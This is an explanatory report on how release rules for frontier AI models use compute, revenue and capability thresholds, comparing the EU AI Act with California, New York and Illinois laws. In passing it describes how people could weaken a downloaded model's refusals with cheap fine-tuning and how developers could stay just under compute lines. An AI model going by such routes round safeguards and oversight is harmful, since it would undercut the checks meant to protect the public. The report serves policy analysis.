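# Capability thresholds and exceptions in rules for releasing frontier AI models

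## What a release threshold measures and what it decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have written rules on what a developer must do when it releases one. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, for example through a chat service or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can download and run it.

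These rules are meant to prevent harms such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so they have to apply before the harm occurs. Lawmakers and companies therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which requirements begin to apply. Models between the same thresholds form a tier and face the same requirements.

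The word "frontier" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability and training computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares that definition with its own, which covers models and systems no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model stops being frontier as others overtake it. California, New York and Illinois instead use a fixed threshold, which a model still meets after others overtake it. They count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI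 Systems*.

### The five parts of a release rule

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a cut-off value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. A rule about release must also specify when someone measures the quantity and how, if at all, anyone can contest the result or depart from it.

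California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, illustrates most of this. The quantity is the number of operations used in training, and the cut-off is 10^26. A second test, annual revenue above $500 million, identifies the large developers, which have heavier duties. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model, although a large developer's transparency report is due only before deployment. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, to report incidents and risk assessments to a state office, and to give whistleblowers a channel and notice of their rights. The list does not include a duty to obtain permission before releasing a model.

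The European Union's AI Act has a clearer version of the fifth part. A departure is a decision to treat a model more leniently (downward) or more strictly (upward) than its tier prescribes. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the provider to test the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the provider may then try to show that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding that number, which could lead to a downward departure. The European Commission may also make an upward departure by bringing a model into the class on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

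A reader told that a model "crossed the threshold" learns only about the quantity and the cut-off, not what the developer must now do or whether anyone can decide otherwise. Heim and Koessler would first ask which risks the rule should counter and which models could pose them, because the choice of quantity depends on the answers.

### Why capability is not yet risk

Training compute, or compute for short, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 10,000 of these chips running for a year.

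A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and its score is evidence of a capability. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, limits on access, and security for the weights. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

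Suppose testers find that a model can guide a novice through producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer could give access only to a dozen vetted vaccine laboratories and log every query. Or it could publish the weights, after which it could not log queries or withdraw access, and a user with some skill could remove the model's refusals. Publishing the weights is clearly riskier, although the test result is the same either way. But if an equally capable model has already been free to download for a year, publishing the new one adds much less to what an attacker could already do, even though the capability is as dangerous as before.

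Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what is already available, and company policies differ in how they count it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a drawback of judging releases by marginal risk. Many releases may each add too little to cross a threshold while the total risk keeps growing. Heim and Koessler add that risk also depends on conditions outside the developer's control, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well public institutions would cope with an attack. The risk from a model can therefore change after release even if the model stays the same.

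### Types of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish three types of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A compute threshold is a number of training operations. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept.

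These quantities differ in how directly they relate to harm. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the prediction task it trains on), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They point out that none of these correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins.

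A risk threshold, by contrast, is easy to write down, but no one can yet reliably estimate whether a given model meets it. For instance, a release rule might cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to more than a thousand deaths. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts this with AI, where developers lack historical data and may face kinds of failure nobody has seen.

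Capability thresholds fall between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that they have become the most common type in company frameworks. For example, OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds differently, by the thing that the quantity describes, and they draw parallels with other regulated fields.

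| The quantity describes | Example for AI | Aim it suits | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small firms | US firms with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Training compute | Concentrating on capital-intensive models | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on their type, need a US clean-air permit |
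| The model's properties | Score at finding software vulnerabilities | Discouraging misuse of particular capabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Scrutinising models that could disrupt society on a large scale | EU law puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users |

The two schemes overlap, but their terms can mislead. Bommasani and colleagues' risk evaluations include tests of a model's performance at cyberattacks, which Koessler and colleagues would call a capability. None of the four rows contains a limit on acceptable risk. Risk can't be read directly from a payroll, a budget, a test result or a user count, and estimating it would require combining several of these.

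Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with the type of threshold that fits the rule's aim, then checking when its value becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can verify it. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can test a model only after building it and learns the number of users only after release. An impact threshold can therefore trigger later duties but cannot govern the first decision to release. Verification matters because developers have an interest in the result. Their report cites an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, as a warning that such a rule may have little effect.

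The report also does not settle on one metric. It advises against using compute alone and recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as its threshold value.

### Selecting models and deciding about them

Some thresholds select models for closer study, while others determine whether a developer may release a model or what safeguards it must have in place first. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds used only for selection, as what they call an initial filter. Because compute is a crude proxy that will often be wrong, they argue, crossing the threshold should trigger light, provisional requirements, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. More burdensome and final requirements should wait for a measurement that tracks risk more closely. They accept some precautions at the compute threshold, including security for the weights, provided that the developer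 can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar division, leaving high-stakes decisions to capability and risk thresholds.

Company frameworks contain a similar split, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as two thresholds applied in sequence. A model crosses the "enabling capability" threshold when it has an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released it without additional safeguards. Crossing this threshold prompts a more rigorous assessment. The "acceptable deployment" threshold then determines whether the company can safely release the model with safeguards in place. A company can therefore announce that its model has reached a dangerous capability level and still release it without breaking its own policy.

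Researchers who disagree about compute thresholds often have different functions in mind. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers favour these thresholds if governments implement them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would accept them alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is crude but reply that her critique lacks nuance about the function such a threshold can serve.

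The reply seems strong for harmless models that the filter catches, since the developer pays for some tests and may then be free of further duties. It seems weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because no tests follow and the more accurate later thresholds are never applied. Bommasani and colleagues describe a partial remedy in the EU AI Act, under which a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that may pose systemic risk even though it falls below the numerical threshold.

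Most thresholds in American law currently select which models or developers a rule covers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's act as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. The federal government relies on voluntary measures, and bills to require evaluation before deployment have not become law, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. This may change, as *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. If a legislature attached such a power to a threshold that earlier lawmakers had picked for a reporting duty, the crudeness of the proxy would matter much more.

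### Cases on the wrong side of the line

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses dangerous ones. Thresholds based on developer size can be both. Bommasani and colleagues observe that such a threshold could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with highly influential models. The same threshold could catch a very large company that works in another industry and is only experimenting with AI.

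Changing the headcount cut-off would not fix this. A lower one would cover DeepSeek but also many more firms of no interest, while a higher one would exclude those firms but miss more developers. For any one quantity, moving the cut-off reduces one of these errors and increases the other. Reducing both requires a quantity more closely related to the danger than headcount, which has little to do with what a company's models can do.

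Errors of this sort come with any rule in the legal sense, which is a provision that fixes in advance which facts decide a case. A standard states an aim and leaves its application to later judgement. "A developer must file a report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations" is a rule, and "a developer must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes the two by timing, since a rule's content is set before people act and a standard's is set afterwards. Kaplow treats complexity separately, so a provision with twenty cut-offs and a page of definitions can still be a rule.

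*From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies a similar contrast to frontier AI, where "principles" roughly correspond to standards. According to the paper, rules give companies more certainty and make compliance easier to check, but companies may follow them mechanically or exploit loopholes.

One law can contain both a rule and a standard. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a rule. A provider that contests the result has to show that its model poses no systemic risk. Deciding that requires judgement about the particular model, as applying a standard does.

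## Training compute as a trigger

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are useful only if a developer can tell whether its model exceeds them. Developers usually estimate the total number of operations instead of counting them, and the result depends on which computation the law includes as well as on the arithmetic.

### Estimating training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training it predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and a procedure then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that become the model's weights) to make the prediction slightly better. A prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 operations. Working out the adjustment takes about twice as many, so 4. This gives the usual estimate:

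training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The words "used per token" matter because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token. For example, a hypothetical model might have 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, and be trained on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold. Using all 500 billion parameters in the formula would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model far above the threshold.

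The developer then trains the model further to improve its mathematics and programming, which takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the EU threshold and changes its legal class, even though less than a fifth of the computation came after the first run.

Outsiders seldom know how many tokens a developer used. The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides for both methods. Ten thousand Nvidia A100 chips running for 12 weeks at 40% of their rated speed perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. At 45%, they perform about 1.02 × 10^25. An error of five percentage points in the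 assumed share would therefore put the hypothetical model on the other side of the 10^25 threshold, but a model with ten times the compute would exceed it either way.

### What the laws count and require

The AI Act counts cumulative computation. Its recitals include any activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest run), fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic training data. California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording to one another. They count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) or other material modification that the developer applies. Their definitions do not mention synthetic data. They count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot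 stay under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

The provider of a model over 10^25 FLOP must test it, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure it against attack. The provider also loses the exemption from some of the Act's documentation duties that models released under a free and open-source licence can get. The European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

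The Commission's guidelines set a second, much lower threshold that helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula above, that amount would be about 17 trillion tokens.

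The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its reference examples came from universities and non-profit research groups, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It therefore chose the number by looking at who trains models of a given size. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. It will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

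A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the hypothetical model at 1.1 × 10^25, that would be about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold.

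The three American laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and use the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

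New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them (trained to imitate their outputs), according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment added California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), contains neither the cost test nor the clause on distilled models.

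The New York bill comes closest of the three to a condition for release. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, so a developer can meet the condition no matter how dangerous the model is. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further in checking what developers do, by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its transparency and risk-management duties, but does not decide whether the developer may release a model.

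| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP or operations) | What crossing it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
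| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue: published safety framework and risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also undergo a yearly audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
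| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models using biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The New York State Senate's official listing, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), confirms the New York date, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* gives the Illinois one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first of these instruments. It also set a separate threshold for computing clusters, which applied to the machines a company had, whatever it trained on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts that threshold at 10^20 operations per second combined with fast networking.

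### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger on largely practical grounds. Developers can estimate it cheaply before training, so the law can impose duties while there is still time to prepare. Developers also cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because this will usually produce a worse model if the methods and data stay the same. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

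Large runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari agrees that this makes compute detectable but notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a partial check today, although they do not cover a developer's own data centres or add up work spread over several providers. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Counters built into chips would measure compute more directly. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them.

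Regulators could verify reported compute, but they mostly do not do so now. The possibility of verification still gives compute an advantage over most alternatives, because a false report would have to agree with purchase records, electricity bills and what many employees remember. Reporting a false figure is riskier in California, whose act protects employees who report violations, and in Illinois, whose act provides for employee reports. The New York bill has no such provisions.

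The advantage for small developers is likely to shrink. As chips improve, 10^26 operations cost less, so a fixed threshold starts to cover companies with less money. A 2024 California bill addressed this by also requiring that the compute cost more than $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*). But once 10^26 operations cost less than that, the bill would have stopped covering models trained with that much compute, even though they were no less capable than before. The governor vetoed the bill and then convened the working group that produced the California report (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

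The revenue test that followed avoids both problems and reserves the heaviest duties for companies that can afford them. But revenue has no direct connection to danger. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would count as small, whatever its model can do.

### Hooker's case against compute

Sara Hooker's objections concern the link between compute and harm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which summarises them for policymakers, separates two claims behind a compute threshold: that more compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk. Hooker led Cohere's research arm at the time, and Cohere has an interest in which models the law covers because it develops language models.

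The primer disputes the first claim by arguing that developers can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. They can remove duplicate or poor material from the data, fine-tune the model, connect it to tools or use a better design. Examples of better designs are convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition in 2012, and the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and made today's language models possible. The primer disputes the second claim by pointing to the contents of the training data, the setting in which people use the model and the developer's safety work. It contrasts compute with birth weight, which is used for thresholds in medicine and has a direct and well-evidenced relation to harm.

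The primer's most striking evidence is that some small models beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has about 22 times as many parameters. But the laws count operations, not parameters. Falcon's developer reported about 3.5 trillion training tokens, and Meta reported about 15 trillion for Llama 3. The formula therefore gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama, a difference of only about 5 times. This still supports Hooker's argument, since a law that ranked the two by compute would put them in the wrong order, but it is much weaker evidence than the difference in size suggests.

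Another of the primer's objections is weaker now than it was in 2024. The primer warned then that the thresholds would overlook immediate risks because probably no existing model met them. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring now counts a handful of models above 10^26 operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, lawmakers will soon have the opposite worry, that ordinary commercial models will cross a threshold meant for the most advanced.

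The objection about gaming seems sound for models close to a threshold. The developer of the invented model could stay out of the EU's higher tier by skipping the last 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The model would lose some mathematical ability, which a company somewhat behind the frontier might accept but one competing at the frontier probably would not.

### Algorithmic efficiency

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to greater capability over time, because researchers keep finding better designs, training methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given result. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that requires *C* today will require *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years.

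Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold each year, after three years a developer can reach the same capability with 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it improves sixfold each year, the developer needs only 10^25/216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the EU's 10^23 line for general-purpose models, so a regulator following the EU's lines would initially leave the model out of both tiers. The guidelines allow the Commission to treat a model below 10^23 as general-purpose if it is exceptionally capable across many tasks, but someone would first have to identify the model.

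The true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-modelling performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. Threefold is close to their central estimate, and sixfold is a little above the range. Their data end in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length, so the faster case is worth considering. The estimate also concerns how well a model predicts text, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or slower.

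Efficiency improvements also help the largest developers, who can apply them to bigger runs. The most capable models may therefore stay above the threshold even as models below it gain older capabilities. So these improvements weaken a threshold much more when it is meant to contain a capability than when it is meant to help find out what the newest models can do.

### Reasoning at the time of use

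Training compute is used before release, while inference compute is used each time the model answers and can improve the answer considerably. For example, a model may write out a long chain of reasoning before replying, or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary arrangements attaches any duty to inference compute.

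For example, suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and the user can test each attempt. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A user who could not tell a working attack from a failed one would gain much less. Repeated attempts therefore help more with software attacks than with, say, laboratory instructions that take weeks to try.

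The computation involved is small compared with a training run. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so the hypothetical model needs 10^11 FLOP per token. A hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take 10^18 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the model's training compute. Even if a law counted this as training compute, the total would barely change.

In Ansari's illustration, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once might need only 10^24 if the model can reason longer or sample repeatedly. The figures are hypothetical, and the exchange rate between training and inference compute will vary greatly by task. If the figures held for some dangerous task, the model would fall below both the European and the American compute thresholds.

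Training for reasoning also made compute a less reliable guide to which models are more capable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which the company had released about six months earlier. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI finding larger gains in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning, than in another very large initial training run. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable on most tests.

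This is good evidence against tiers that use compute to make fine distinctions between frontier models, but weaker evidence against the EU's threshold, which both models very probably exceeded. OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch expected the company's next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and reuse

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student benefits from the computation used to train the teacher, but the student's developer does not have to repeat it. The wording of the law largely determines what counts as the student's training compute.

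A hypothetical teacher model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. It generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and a student model with 10 billion parameters is trained on them.

| Computation included | Total for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Also the teacher's work in writing the text | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's training | more than 10^26 |

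The second figure seems to apply under the AI Act, because the Act's recitals include synthetic data, and it is below the EU's higher line. The first figure appears to apply under the state laws, because a student trained from scratch on another model's text is not clearly a modification of that model. Only the third figure would put the student over the American line. New York's original clause on distilled models did not require adding the teacher's computation, but it applied only if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million, which this student's probably would not have.

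Missing such a student is more serious the more of its teacher's dangerous capability it retains. A student of this size will usually be weaker overall than its teacher, but it can nearly match the teacher in a narrow area that its training text covers thoroughly.

Fine-tuning can take far less compute still. Training the first invented model, with its 50 billion active parameters, on another 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. That may be enough to weaken its refusals or improve one skill. The EU's one-third line for this model is more than 100,000 times higher. California's 2024 bill would have set a separate, even higher line of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

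Under the current state laws, a fine-tuned version of a frontier model still counts as a frontier model, because the compute total includes the original training run. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 10^26 operations and spends a few thousand dollars removing its refusals therefore seems to have no duties as a frontier developer. This may be reasonable if the original developer has to consider such changes before publishing the weights, but it leaves nobody responsible for changes that the original developer did not foresee.

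Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, describe two related methods besides fine-tuning and heavy use of inference. A developer can reuse components of existing models, or add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. In both cases the new model starts with abilities gained through earlier computation. Counting that computation would close much of the gap, but a developer that builds on someone else's model may not know how much was used.

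### Narrow scientific models

Executive Order 14110 set the training-compute threshold for models using biological sequence data at one-thousandth of its general threshold. These models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A comparatively small one might help design a biological agent even though it could not hold a conversation or write a program.

Training a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion letters of DNA would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The revoked order would have required a report on this model, but its training compute is far below the thresholds set by the EU (10^25) and the states (10^26).

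Lowering the compute thresholds would not bring a dangerous scientific model under these rules, because they cover only general-purpose models. The European Commission's examples exclude a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP from the EU's duties because it cannot generate language or images and performs only a narrow set of tasks. The state laws cover only models trained on a broad data set and designed for general output. To cover scientific models, lawmakers would need a separate category with its own threshold, as the executive order had.

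The lower threshold also had drawbacks. Most models of DNA or proteins serve medicine and basic research, and many come from universities, which a general threshold is meant to exempt.

### Compute as a first filter

In response to these problems, Heim and Koessler argue that compute should be used only to select models for study. How well this approach works depends on the order in which models acquire a dangerous capability.

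If a dangerous capability first appears in one of the largest models, a compute threshold will trigger tests of that model. Models trained with less compute may reach the same capability a year or two later and fall below the threshold, but by then governments and developers will know from the tests that the danger exists and roughly what produces it. Rising efficiency and ordinary distillation both tend to bring a capability to these models only after a larger one has it.

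A training-compute filter may select the right model for testing, but tests with a small inference budget can miss what users will later obtain with a large one. The filter fails for narrow biological models, whose development may never involve the largest general models. It also fails when a developer well below the compute threshold makes a discovery before others do. The California Legislature acknowledged in its act's findings that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

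The burden of a false alarm also matters. For a smaller developer, SB 53's transparency report contains little more than contact details, a release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A crude filter is easy to defend there because catching a harmless model adds very little work. The EU's duties are heavier, so the provider's opportunity to contest the presumption is more important.

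### Moving the line and combining it with other measures

The most obvious remedy is to update the threshold. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed the same. The Act allows the Commission to change it but gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

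Raising the threshold makes sense if it is meant to identify the most advanced models. If it is meant to catch any model with a certain dangerous capability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. No single threshold can serve both aims for long. With compute doubling every six months, a threshold that kept pace with the frontier would rise from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 in three years. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a threshold that tracked a fixed capability would fall to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period, about 1,700 times smaller.

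Erben and colleagues' change would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from the hypothetical model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, without anyone testing it. That would be acceptable if experience had shown models of this size to be safe, but less acceptable if the only reason were that larger models now exist.

Lawmakers can also combine compute with other measures. A law that requires high compute *and* high revenue covers fewer models than one based on compute alone. This reduces false alarms and the burden on small firms, but it misses more models that should be covered. Coverage expands if a model qualifies through high compute *or* some other warning sign. The clause on distilled models in New York's first text and the separate biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 worked this way, as does the EU's power to designate models below its compute threshold. American lawmakers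 have recently narrowed coverage by using revenue tests to limit the heavier duties and by dropping the distillation clause.

In other work that Ansari discusses, Pistillo and colleagues accept compute thresholds as a practical device but also want capability evaluations and post-release monitoring. These additions would address several of the failures above. Evaluations can catch a small model with an unusual ability, if something prompts the developer to run them, and monitoring can reveal what users achieve with long reasoning or many attempts. Ansari finds that commercial providers already have the technical basis for 15 of 20 possible controls at the time of use. Controls that depend on a provider's platform are less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

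Replacing compute as the trigger would also mean giving up some of its advantages. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions. The California Legislature told it to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. A compute threshold is simple and gives developers that advance notice, and outsiders could verify it with better checks. A test of the finished model cannot give developers notice before training.

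## How test results are turned into release tiers

Test results come later than an estimate of training compute, but they measure the danger much more directly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do, lists twelve companies with published policies on how they test models for severe risks and respond to the results. Each policy has to link a harm that nobody can safely reproduce, such as a biological attack, to something that testers can measure.

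### From a scenario to a safeguard

The link has seven steps. The example below concerns a known pathogen, and its score and cut-off are invented.

| Step | Example | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario of harm | A person with some training in biology produces and releases a known pathogen | Which attackers and attacks to plan for |
| Capability required | Helping that person find and correct mistakes in the laboratory | What prevents such people from succeeding today |
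| Stand-in tasks | Finding the fault in a harmless laboratory protocol | How closely the task resembles the real work |
| Score | 57% of answers correct | How many attempts and which tools the model gets |
| Cut-off | 50% | How far below an expert's score is low enough |
| Tier | Possible biological danger | Whether one high score is sufficient |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, protection against theft of the weights | How well they must work |

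The score is the only number in the chain that comes from a measurement, and it depends on all the choices before it. If an amateur's main obstacle is obtaining the pathogen, and laboratory mistakes matter much less, a model could answer every protocol question correctly and still add little to the danger. A low score could also understate the danger if the model is poor at protocols but good at finding a supplier that does not check its customers.

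A developer may be tempted to start with an available benchmark and assume that it measures the danger, instead of starting with a scenario of harm and choosing a test for it. The result looks just as precise, and the only way to detect the problem is to ask the developer which scenario the benchmark is meant to represent.

The last step differs between dangers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, attaches separate safeguards to each capability. If a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the company must protect its weights against most criminal groups and insiders. Before external release, the company also needs refusals or filters robust enough to deny malicious users meaningful help.

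If a model can automate AI research, the company must protect the model's weights against the most capable state hackers and make a safety case before its own staff use the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The requirements for cyberattack capabilities are looser. The company studies whether the model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its value for defence, and if so, it considers restrictions such as releasing the model only to verified users.

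The same model can therefore be in a high tier for one danger and a low tier for another. Under the template, the security measures must be ready before the company develops a model that reaches the threshold, so the company has to forecast the model's test scores. It does this with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to data from earlier models that relate performance to training compute.

### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

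Most tests in company policies are better at showing that a model is safe than at showing that it is dangerous, because they check for skills that a dangerous capability requires. If a person can't produce a pathogen without correcting faulty protocols, a model that can't find the faults can't guide anyone through the whole process. But a model that finds them may still fail at some other necessary step.

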